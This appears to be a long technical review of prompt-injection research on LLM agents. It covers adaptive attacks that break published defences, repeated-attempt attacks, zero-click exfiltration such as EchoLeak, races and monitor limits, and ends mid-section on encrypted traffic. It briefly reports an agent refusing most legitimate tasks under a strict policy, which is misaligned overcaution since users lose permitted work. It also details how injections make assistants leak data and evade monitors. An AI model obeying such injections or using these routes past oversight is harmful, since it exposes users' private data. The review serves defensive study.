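*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, March 2025), an early study of this kind, tested eight defences on two agents built on small open models, with 100 attack cases. The attackers had the weights of the models and of any detector, and optimised the text of each attack against the defence in use. Every defence failed in more than half of the cases. With no defence, one of the two agents had fallen for only 9 per cent of the original attacks, so its low rate on fixed attacks was a poor guide to how it would do against this attacker.

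One of the eight defences was a detector trained to recognise injections. It caught 61 per cent of the original attacks, but only 1 per cent of the adapted attacks on one agent and 10 per cent on the other. The models are now old and were weak even then, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, extended the approach to 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop injections and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's restrictions. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method that seemed most likely to work. Three methods were automated: one used gradients, one trained a model to write attacks, and one searched by repeatedly altering promising candidates. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants.

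Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. The table gives results for some of those aimed at injections.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 96% |
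| PromptGuard | Screens text with a small trained classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a small trained classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | 95% |

The success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks was as low as 1 per cent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against Meta-SecAlign. A designer who saw only those results might have concluded that all three defences nearly solved the problem.

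The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors. They caution against ranking the defences by these numbers because they used different benchmarks for different defences. The gap between the results for fixed and adaptive attacks is much larger than differences between benchmarks are likely to explain.

*AttriGuard* did better in its developers' own adaptive test. They adapted the search method from *The Attacker Moves Second* and gave it a description of each defence and information about which tool calls the defence had blocked. With Gemini 2.5 as the agent's model, the attack success rate against *AttriGuard* rose from zero on the fixed set to 6.6 per cent. The rates against the other defences in this test ranged from 29.5 to 82 per cent. The percentages fit a sample of 61 scenarios, so 6.6 per cent would be four successes, with a Wilson interval of roughly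 3 to 16 per cent. The developers do not present *AttriGuard* as provably robust, and an outside team with a different method might find more successful attacks.

Even among adaptive tests, results depend heavily on the attacker and the target. Meta-SecAlign failed 96 per cent of the time in tests by Nasr and colleagues, but at most 12.5 per cent of the time in *PIPETTE*. Part of the reason is that *PIPETTE* tested it on a small model, which the same attack hijacked only 17.5 per cent of the time with no defence. *PIPETTE* also used a very small language model, with 4 billion parameters, to write the attacks. An adaptive attacker can be anything from a weak program to hundreds of people competing, so a low attack success rate is informative only if the attacker was strong enough to break comparable systems.

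### One attempt against many

Most of these attackers had many attempts per task, and the test counted a single success as a win. If an attack has probability $p$ of succeeding on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the email assistant's defences let through 1 per cent of hostile emails, the attacker has a 14 per cent chance of at least one success after 15 emails and a 92 per cent chance after 250. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't. An attacker who repeats a failed email may achieve nothing, but one who learns from the failure may raise the chance of success.

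*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the effect of repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played both attacker and defender across 21 scenarios, in 945 contests overall. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier responses. The defender started each round with no memory of earlier rounds, much as the email assistant would if it handled each email in a new session.

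| Defender | Attack success rate after 1 round | After up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives a slightly higher range of 8.3 to 19.0 per cent for 15 rounds. In both versions, a single-attempt test would have made the models look almost immune. The success rate was still rising when the contests ended.

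The increase could come from repetition rather than learning. A 1 per cent chance of success per round would give 14 per cent after 15 rounds, which is close to the result for Gemini. Jain and colleagues tested this further on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, while those with the same number of attempts but no history won none of 36. Learning therefore mattered much more than repetition, at least in these scenarios.

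The researchers had revised their scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which probably widened the gap between one round and 15. The agents also had no real tools. An attack counted as successful if the defender's response broke a rule, for example by revealing a password, even though the password was not sent anywhere.

Results varied widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In a follow-up with 60 contests per defender, attackers got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a protected password 30 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 3 times. In a scenario that relied on forged authority, they succeeded 26 times against Gemini and never against Claude. An attacker who knew which model the email assistant used could choose the attack more likely to work against it.

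Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, so these percentages are not estimates for their current products. Anyone reporting a figure for a newer model would also need to say how many attempts the attacker had and what the attacker could see between attempts. An attack success rate of 1 per cent after 250 emails means much stronger protection than the same rate after a single email.

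### Are such attackers realistic?

He and colleagues call their own all-knowing attacker unlikely in practice and include it to stress-test the defence. Much of this research can fairly be criticised for assuming such an attacker. A stranger who emails the assistant usually can't see the user's request or read the gate's decisions, and may not get hundreds of attempts before the user notices.

Some of the assumptions are still easy to satisfy. The code for OpenClaw and the open-source version of *enclawed* is public, so anyone can read the rules. An attacker can also install a copy of the assistant, give it likely requests such as paying an invoice, and watch every decision it makes. The attacker can make the hundreds of attempts on that copy, then send the victim only the email that worked.

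Jain and colleagues have some evidence on whether an attack developed on a copy works on the original. They saved the sequences of inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed each one three times against all three models. The replays succeeded 67 per cent of the time against the same model, but only 12 per cent of the time against a different one. Practising on a copy therefore looks worthwhile if the attacker knows which model the victim uses, and much less so otherwise. However, the replays kept the original task, while an attacker would have to guess the user's task.

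Attackers also needed less inside knowledge than the objection implies. MELON failed in 76 per cent of cases before the attacker knew how it worked. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people with limited information and feedback collectively beat every defence. They succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

The objection is a good reason not to read these rates as forecasts. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and they gave their attackers generous computing power. Their 95 per cent for Spotlighting means that a determined attacker can probably find an email that works against an assistant that uses it, not that 95 of every 100 hostile emails would succeed. For mass-produced spam, the rate on fixed attacks may be more accurate, and Nasr and colleagues agree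 that simple detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Making it harder for attackers to practise can also help. In a test by Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 contests against a defender with no memory of earlier attempts, and in 17 of 54 against one with a record of them. An email assistant that kept a record of suspicious messages from each sender might benefit in a similar way, but not against an attacker who had practised on a private copy of the assistant.

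### Attacks that are merely new

An attacker who knows nothing about a defence can still beat it with a kind of attack its designers did not prepare for. Generalisation is how well a defence copes with such attacks.

Old attacks can make a defence look better than it is because the model has already learned to resist them. In He and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5, well-known injections that openly tell the model to drop its instructions succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time with no defence and 1.4 per cent with the PromptGuard classifier. The low rate with PromptGuard was therefore almost entirely due to the model's own resistance, and the researchers suspect that the older wording was common in its training data. Injections that posed as messages from the user succeeded 33 per cent of the time without a defence and 20 per cent with PromptGuard.

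Developers often try to improve generalisation by collecting successful attacks and training the agent to resist them. *PIPETTE* tested whether a larger collection gives a safer agent. It ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice tasks, then retrained each model on each tool's successful attacks in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, and supervised fine-tuning trained it to copy correct behaviour.

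PISmith found more successful attacks against both models, 7,132 to 4,282 against Qwen3-4B and 1,783 to 1,671 against Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then tested the retrained agents on 40 new tasks with three attack methods not used in training. The table shows each agent's result against the method that worked best on it.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
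|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The larger collection produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four comparisons. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), a Help Net Security news report, puts the largest difference at 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other three differences are only one or two tasks out of 40, so "three of four" overstates the result. Zorz also notes that the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the unprotected Qwen model. The agents trained on PISmith's collection were easier to hijack than those trained on RL-Hammer's, but this does not mean that training made them more vulnerable than before.

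*PIPETTE* suggests that the attack tools kept rewording the same few tricks. To check, the paper used a language model to describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, grouped the descriptions into strategies, and scored from 0 to 1 how well those strategies explained a set of attacks that neither tool had produced. The score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the early stages, even as its collection grew. A language model also did the scoring, so the exact values deserve some caution.

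Their own tool earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy it hasn't found before. Its collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen, and agents trained on it had the lowest worst-case rate in all four comparisons, between 2.5 and 20 per cent. So a large collection does no harm in itself, and the variety of the extra attacks seems to be what matters.

The full *PIPETTE* method, which also changes how the agent learns, brought the average success rate of fixed attacks below half a per cent on both small models. When attackers could make about 250 attempts per task, they succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. The highest rate was for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, down from 92.5 per cent before the training. However, the attacks came from the 4-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might have succeeded more often.

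### A general warning and a policy for known attacks

An attack can also be new because of where it arrives. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that work with another team's service. The attacker controls that service and puts instructions in its error messages, which the agent has to read to fix the fault. Across ten attacks, five models and four programming languages, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 2,845 of 3,000 runs (94.8 per cent).

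The researchers then placed the same text in three locations. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, the attack succeeded 2.2 per cent of the time from a project document, 57.8 per cent from a log file, and 97.8 per cent from an error message returned in response to the agent's action. The three locations ranked in the same order for GPT-5.4-mini. A test that used only documents would have made both models look fairly safe from text that nearly always worked elsewhere. This is a reason to test the email assistant with attacks placed in the bank's replies and the shared documents as well as in the emails.

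Rewording some attacks also raised their success rates. Three of the ten attacks succeeded only 0 to 13.3 per cent of the time against the commercial products Codex and Claude Code. When Fu and colleagues rephrased the requests less explicitly, keeping the same goal and route, the rates rose to between 33.3 and 73.3 per cent. The products had apparently been responding partly to a request's wording, and not only to what it would do.

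Fu and colleagues also tried two additions to the agent's standing instructions. The first was a general warning that tool outputs and error messages may contain unsafe instructions. The second was a detailed policy that restricted the kinds of action used in the attacks, such as reading secrets, changing permissions and repeating a step as often as an error message demands. For each attack, the researchers gave the agent a legitimate task that needed a similar action.

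| Addition | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Policy for these attacks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Policy for these attacks | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The general warning barely helped Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same ten attacks had succeeded against it 98 per cent of the time in the main test on the Python project. The detailed policy stopped most attacks on both models, but GPT-5.4-mini then completed only about a fifth of the legitimate tasks. Much of its apparent security came from refusing nearly everything. An email assistant that refused four out of five genuine bills would be hard to hijack, but its user would have to pay most bills by hand.

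The policy worked best against the attack that traps an agent in a loop of repeated attempts. It stopped every such attack on both models and blocked none of the matching legitimate tasks, because that attack has a distinctive pattern that a rule can describe. The other attacks used actions that are sometimes legitimate, such as changing a file's permissions, and a rule based only on the action can't separate what the user wanted from what the attacker wanted.

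Jain and colleagues found a similarly uneven effect from adding one paragraph that told the model to trust its main task over later text that contradicts it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7 to 25.9 per cent. In the two scenarios that relied on forged authority, the rate fell to zero. In the password scenario, attacks succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph. Revealing the password did not require the model to accept a contradictory instruction, so the advice may not have applied.

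Fu and colleagues wrote their detailed policy with the ten attacks in mind and tested it on those same ten. Like Metere's template results, the low attack success rates show that the rules cover the attacks they describe. The researchers did not test the policy against other kinds of attack or against an attacker who had read it, and the rewording results from Codex and Claude Code suggest that either could raise the success rates considerably.

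## Why can an attack that only reads data escape detection?

The reconciliation check compares the real changes, $D$, with the successful actions in the audit log, $S$. It doesn't rely on a list of known attacks, so rewording an email doesn't help an attacker get past it. But reading a document changes nothing, so an attack that only reads data leaves the check with no change to compare with the log.

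### A leak with matching records

Suppose the user of the email assistant is selling a flat, and a private document gives the lowest price they would accept, 310,000 euros. A prospective buyer sends an email containing an injection. When the user asks for a summary of the week's email, the model reads the injection, searches the documents for the price and discloses it to the buyer.

The document search appears in neither $D$ nor $S$. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, the runtime logs every tool call, but $S$ includes only irreversible actions that succeeded. An investigator might later notice in the log that the assistant searched the documents during a task about email, but the check does not use that entry.

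The result then depends on how the price leaves. The table assumes that the assistant also has a tool for opening web pages.

| How the price leaves | Real changes ($D$) | Logged successes ($S$) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message to the buyer that bypasses the gate | Message buyer | Nothing | F1, gate bypass |
| A message to the buyer that the gate approves | Message buyer | Message buyer | OK |
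| A web request that the runtime treats as reading | Nothing | Nothing | OK |
| A request by the user's browser as it displays the answer | Nothing | Nothing | OK |

The approved message passes because the check doesn't cover its content. That attack is not strictly read-only, since it sends a message, which both records show. The two web requests are read-only exfiltration, which Metere's threat model excludes.

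### When does an outbound request count as an action?

Opening a web page also sends data, because the site receives the full address the agent requested. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an address can contain private information and that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* calls an action irreversible if the runtime can't restore the previous state by itself, and gives sending an email as an example. By that definition, a request that tells the buyer the price is also irreversible. But the paper lists network access among the runtime's capabilities without classifying it as either reversible or irreversible. A designer who thinks of opening a page as reading will leave it out of $S$.

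Adding page visits to $S$ would make the check report audit forgery for every visit, even when the user had asked for the page. $D$ covers a chosen set of objects that the agent can change, and the buyer's web server is not one of them, so every visit would be in $S$ but not in $D$.

The operator could fix this by adding to $D$ an independent record of network traffic, such as the log of a gateway that every relevant action must pass through, which Zhao recommends for finding missing entries. But both records would then show one request to the buyer's site, and $D$ would equal $S$ again. The added record would expose a request that bypassed the gate, but it would not show that an approved request carried the price.

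Restricting destinations helps more. The network guard in Metere's *enclawed* restricts them in strict mode and records a violation if an add-on tries to reach a host that the add-on did not declare. The default mode does not enforce the restriction. In either mode, the guard handles only requests that the runtime makes.

What the agent writes may cause other programs to make requests. Many chat apps fetch a preview of any link in a message. The security company PromptArmor, which is separate from the defence of the same name, warns that private data can leave this way as soon as an agent replies, without the user clicking the link. It lists OpenClaw used through Telegram as exposed by default.

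### Why leak scanners do not close the gap

To counter read-only exfiltration, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* recommends adding a leak scanner or a gate that accounts for the data's sensitivity. Metere's own scanner misses paraphrased content and text that appears only in an image, so the *enclawed* paper calls it a backstop.

The flat's lowest price does not look like a card number or an access key, so the scanner would let it through. The operator could add "310,000" to the list, but the scanner would still miss "a little over three hundred thousand". It would also block a harmless message about another flat that costs 310,000 euros.

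A language model could detect more paraphrases, but it would also need information about who may receive which facts. For example, a sentence about the price that is routine in a message to the user's estate agent would be a leak in a message to the buyer.

Leaks can also escape a scanner that checks each request separately. Lan, Kaul and colleagues ran an agent 480 times on web pages containing injections in *Silent Egress* (2026). The agent sent private data to the researchers' server in about 89 per cent of runs, and checks of its final answer missed 95 per cent of the successful attacks. When an attack split the data across several requests, a measure of leakage in any one request fell by 73 per cent, and simple leak scanners missed the attack.

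The 89 per cent is not a good estimate for a well-built assistant, because Lan and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, put the private data directly in its prompt and did not filter the pages. Their comparison of defences is more useful. They found that defences in the prompt offered limited protection, while network controls, such as a list of permitted domains, worked considerably better.

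### EchoLeak

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes a leak of this kind, in which researchers at the security company Aim got Microsoft 365 Copilot to disclose private data to an outsider. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats.

The attacker only had to send the victim an email. If the victim later asked Copilot about a related topic, Copilot could retrieve that email along with genuine material. While displaying the answer, the victim's browser then made a request that carried private data to the attacker, without the victim having to click on anything.

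The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chat messages and the files and emails it had retrieved. It got past several protections, among them a classifier meant to catch injections and a filter that removed links to outside sites. It could also stop Copilot from citing the malicious email as a source, which removed a clue the victim might have noticed.

Metere's check would probably have found nothing, because Copilot read documents and wrote an answer, but the browser made the request that leaked the data. A log of Copilot's own actions could have been complete and accurate without showing the leak.

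Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

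This type of leak was already known. In the Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher recalls reporting a no-click leak in ChatGPT and Bing Chat in early 2023. Microsoft responded that May by restricting which images Bing Chat could load. Copilot also restricted image sources, but the EchoLeak attack bypassed this.

In a related flaw called Shadowleak, an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, when connected to the user's Gmail account, send private data from the inbox to an attacker's site. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request carrying this data came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the user's browser and their company's computers might not show it. With EchoLeak, monitoring the browser's traffic could have shown the request. OpenAI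 fixed Shadowleak in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

### Testing 28 models with a web tool

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models allowed such a leak. The test agent could open web pages and search a fictional company's internal database, which contained a secret. The user asked it to summarise an article that contained a hidden injection, and the attack succeeded if the secret reached the researchers' server.

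The researchers used 89 injections in 12 versions each, which made 1,068 attempts per model. They added no defences beyond each model's own training.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 nano and four others | 0.0% |

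The other 15 models had rates between 0.1 and 8.2 per cent. Rall and colleagues found no clear link with model size. The larger of two Hermes 4 models leaked less than the smaller (0.1 against 6.0 per cent), but the larger of two Qwen3 models leaked more (28.3 against 8.2 per cent). The researchers think training matters more than size, and they attribute the low rates of OpenAI's models to being trained to rank instructions by source.

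The overall rates understate how well the undisguised attack worked, because they include versions that disguised the injection so heavily that no model could follow it. The undisguised version succeeded more than 12 per cent of the time across all models, compared with an average of about 7.5 per cent for all versions. The researchers also tried each version only once per model and did not adapt it after a failure. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones.

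In the successful attacks, the agent used the same web tool to read the article and to send the secret. A runtime that treats page visits as reading would have recorded no irreversible action in any of these runs, so $D$ and $S$ would have matched.

### The confinement problem

This problem predates language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. If the program does its job badly, the customer can see the wrong results, but there is generally no sign when it leaks the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

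In the email assistant, the model takes the place of the program, and the buyer whose injection it follows takes the place of the program's owner. Lampson described three kinds of route by which the data can get out:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a shared folder.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the program's bill, which could encode some of the customer's data. For the assistant, it could be a message to the buyer.
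- Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed.

Total isolation, which forbids a program from calling any other program, would prevent every leak, but Lampson considered it quite impractical. An isolated email assistant could not pay a bill or send a message.

Lampson's alternative was to let the customer determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. If the user writes the reply to the buyer and the assistant only sends it, the price cannot affect the wording. But then the user does most of the work. Accepting some leakage but limiting it takes less effort from the user. If the assistant has to choose one of eight fixed replies, the choice can convey at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, far less than free text can.

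A confined program must also keep no data between uses. Otherwise, an assistant could read the price today, store it in long-term memory and disclose it next week.

### What a monitor can enforce

A gate that checks an agent's actions is an execution monitor, a program that observes each relevant action and can stop the run before an action breaks a policy. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce. Because a monitor observes only the current run up to the present moment, it can enforce a policy only if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing later can undo it. Theorists call such policies safety properties.

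According to the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a monitor can enforce policies such as "only Alice can read this file" and "send no message after reading this file", but not "the average run takes three seconds", because an average depends on other runs. It also can't enforce "this value is not correlated with that one", which is close to what the user wants for the price and the assistant's messages.

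The theorem also assumes that the monitor can stop the actions it watches. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's result to cover actions that a monitor can observe but not prevent. A gate inside Copilot's runtime probably could not have observed or prevented the browser's request in EchoLeak.

### Two runs of the same assistant

Suppose the assistant has read the private document for a legitimate reason, such as summarizing it for the user. The user then asks it to offer the buyer a day for a viewing. Assistant A ignores the price when it chooses the day. Assistant B follows the buyer's injection and chooses the day based on whether the price is above 300,000 euros.

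| Lowest price in the document | Assistant A offers | Assistant B offers |
|---|---|---|
| 310,000 euros | Thursday | Thursday |
| 290,000 euros | Thursday | Friday |

The buyer can tell from B's answer whether the price is above or below 300,000. The words are harmless in every case, so a leak scanner finds nothing. $D$ and $S$ each contain one message to the buyer.

When the price is 310,000 euros, both assistants read the document and offer Thursday. A monitor that sees only this run has to treat them the same way, although one leaks and the other doesn't. The difference lies in what each would have done at another price. Let $m(p)$ be the assistant's message when the price is $p$ and everything else stays the same. The price has no influence on the message if

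$$m(p)=m(q)\quad\text{for all prices } p \text{ and } q.$$

Assistant A meets this condition. Assistant B does not, because $m(310{,}000)$ is Thursday and $m(290{,}000)$ is Friday.

Clarkson and Schneider developed a general theory of such conditions in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary property classifies each run as acceptable or unacceptable on its own, while a hyperproperty is a condition on a whole set of runs. They showed that secure information flow requires a hyperproperty.

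Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* notes that restricting what a secure system may do can make it insecure. An assistant that picks Thursday or Friday by coin toss reveals nothing about the price. If a designer restricts it to Thursday for high prices and Friday for low ones, it becomes Assistant B. Every run of B was already a possible run of the coin-tossing assistant, so no single run is insecure by itself.

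A tester can look for such a leak by running the assistant many times with each price and comparing how often each day comes up, since a language model's output varies by chance. The test covers only the prices and injections that the tester tried. The runtime can't make this comparison in a real conversation because it has only one price and one run.

### A stricter rule that a monitor can enforce

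Schneider's theorem still allows the designer to enforce a stricter policy than the one they want. The rule "send no message after reading the price document" is a safety property, because the violation happens at the moment the assistant tries to send. If the gate enforces this rule, Assistant B can't tell the buyer anything about the price by message. The gate doesn't need to understand the message or compare it with another run.

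But the rule also blocks Assistant A's harmless reply. If the designer extended the rule to every private document and every outgoing action, the assistant could no longer handle the plumber's bill, because it reads the plumber's quote before making the payment and messaging the flatmate.

The designer could apply the rule only to documents marked as sensitive, but it would then fail to protect unmarked documents. The gate could also ask the user to approve each message instead of blocking it. This would help if the message stated the price, but a user who saw "Thursday" would have no reason to object. Systems that track which data influenced an action can block fewer harmless actions.

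The rule also has to cover every way the price could leak. If it applies only to messages, the assistant could still send the price in a web request, and if it ends with the session, the assistant could reveal the price later from memory.

OpenAI lets an agent open a web address automatically only if an independent index of public web pages already contains that exact address. The index has no access to users' conversations, so it should not contain an address that someone made up to carry the flat's price. If an address is missing from the index, either the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI says in a separate post that the same mechanism covers searches in Deep Research.

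OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient, because many sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere. Strict lists also cause frequent false alarms, and people may learn to click through warnings without thinking. OpenAI's own rule can also cause false alarms. If the plumber sends each customer a private link to their invoice, the link will not be in a public index, and the user will get a warning about a harmless page.

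OpenAI says an address that is already public is much less likely to contain private data, but this does not guarantee that nothing leaks. The rule covers only leaks through the address itself, so it would not stop the assistant from offering the buyer Thursday instead of Friday.

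## How do race conditions, timing leaks and colluding operators limit detection?

Metere's threat model also leaves out race conditions, timing leaks and operators who collude with an attacker. As with a read-only leak, the audit log can match every real change while the user loses money or privacy, so a perfect score on the reconciliation check doesn't rule out any of the three.

### A file that changes after approval

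In a time-of-check to time-of-use race, someone changes something between a check and the action that relies on it. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to send the plumber a quote from the shared folder. The gate inspects the file and approves the message. Before the message tool attaches the file, someone with access to the folder replaces it with a version that accepts a higher price. $D$ and $S$ each contain one message to the plumber, so the check reports no failure.

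Tying an approval to the file's hash prevents a script changed after approval from running, provided that the runtime can always do so. *CVE-2026-32979*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a gap in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.11. When OpenClaw could not tie an approval to an exact file, an attacker could change the approved script before it ran, and the new code would run with OpenClaw's privileges.

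The check can also contain a race. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-43529* (2026), an attacker who could write to the agent's workspace could swap a script while OpenClaw was validating it, so the validator inspected a different file from the one that had passed an earlier test. The flaw affects OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.10, and OSV rates it low, at 2.0 out of 10.

Some races are over before the reconciliation check begins. Suppose an action that bypasses the gate makes a private contract public for a minute, an outsider downloads it, and a second such action makes it private again. If the runtime builds $D$ by comparing the files and their settings before and after the run, it finds no difference. $S$ is also empty, so the two match. Metere explicitly excludes races that finish before the comparison reads the data. Taking snapshots more often would only give the attacker less time. A storage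 service that keeps a history of every change would record both actions, and a $D$ built from that history would expose them as a gate bypass.

### How often agents act on stale information

Agents are prone to races because a model takes seconds to decide what to do about something it has just read. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, removed injection tasks and those that needed only one tool call, and examined the remaining 66 by hand. In 56 of them (85 per cent), a later call relied on information from an earlier call, such as an email or a calendar entry, that could have changed in between. This figure counts opportunities for a race, since nobody attacked the agent.

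Lilienthal and Hong then tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls, using a list that GPT-4o had drawn up from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14 per cent of those in the agent's own plans.
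- Merging two calls into one tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent, which would be from eight to five on 66 tasks. The 12 per cent is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may cover only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14 per cent of 55 is about eight. If so, it leaves out most of the vulnerable runs.

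Merging tools also means that the model can't look at the first result before the second call runs. A tool that read the plumber's invoice and paid it in one step would skip the comparison with the quote. A safer tool would let the model compare the invoice with the quote first, and would then pay only if the invoice still showed the same account number.

### Races that an attacker triggers

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents. The attacker controlled a page the agent visited, but not the agent, its model or the user's computer. In one task, the user wanted a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 while the model was planning and $700 by the time the agent clicked. The agent's log and the shop's records would each show one purchase, so a check that reconciles them would pass.

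All ten agents failed when a price or stock level changed during planning, or when a login code expired. Seven also clicked the wrong thing when the page layout changed. The other three avoided this error because they select buttons through the page's code instead of by their position on the screen.

The researchers built a defence that watches the page while the model plans, then checks for relevant changes immediately before each action. If it finds any, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They added it to one of the ten agents and ran 14 cases ten times each. The race succeeded at least once in every case without the defence and never with it. A warning in the system prompt made no measurable difference.

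The defence leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click, compared with a planning time of around 10 seconds. If a price changes once a minute at a random moment, the chance that it changes during planning is 17 per cent, and the chance that it changes during the gap is 0.2 per cent. An attacker would not choose the moment at random, but Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't use a web page to predict when the model will finish planning.

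The zero measures successful races, not completed tasks, so an agent that cancelled every purchase would also score zero. Many pages change harmlessly because of advertisements and other changing content, and the researchers acknowledge that this can cause unnecessary alerts.

Agents that control a whole desktop have a similar problem. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.51 seconds between an agent's screenshot and its click, over ten tasks. Xu's attacker needs to run code in the user's desktop session, which takes much more access than controlling a page. A defence that rechecked the screen and its open windows just before each click caught all 180 trials of two attacks and raised no false alarms. Without the defence, however, the same attacks redirected the click in only 75 of 180 trials, so many of the attempts it caught would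 have failed anyway.

The defence caught almost none of the trials of a third attack, which changed a web page without changing how it looked. With no defence, this attack succeeded every time against Claude Opus 4.6. Monitoring the page's code might catch it but would miss attacks outside the browser, so Xu recommends combining both kinds of monitoring.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, found only two papers on these races, *Mind the Gap* and a study of ten browser agents.

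Metere's outside control for race conditions is process isolation, which can keep other programs away from the agent's files but does not stop a web page's owner from changing the page or a colleague from editing a shared document. The assistant could copy the quote to a private folder before the gate inspects it, then send that copy. This follows the old operating-system rule of checking and using the same fixed object instead of looking it up twice by name.

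A live web page is harder to keep from changing. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers let an agent briefly freeze part of a page, or submit a click that takes effect only if a stated condition still holds. Shops could similarly accept orders with a maximum price, as stock exchanges do.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

If the email assistant's model runs on another company's servers, every prompt and reply crosses the internet. Encryption hides the words but not the length of each message:

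$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C,$$

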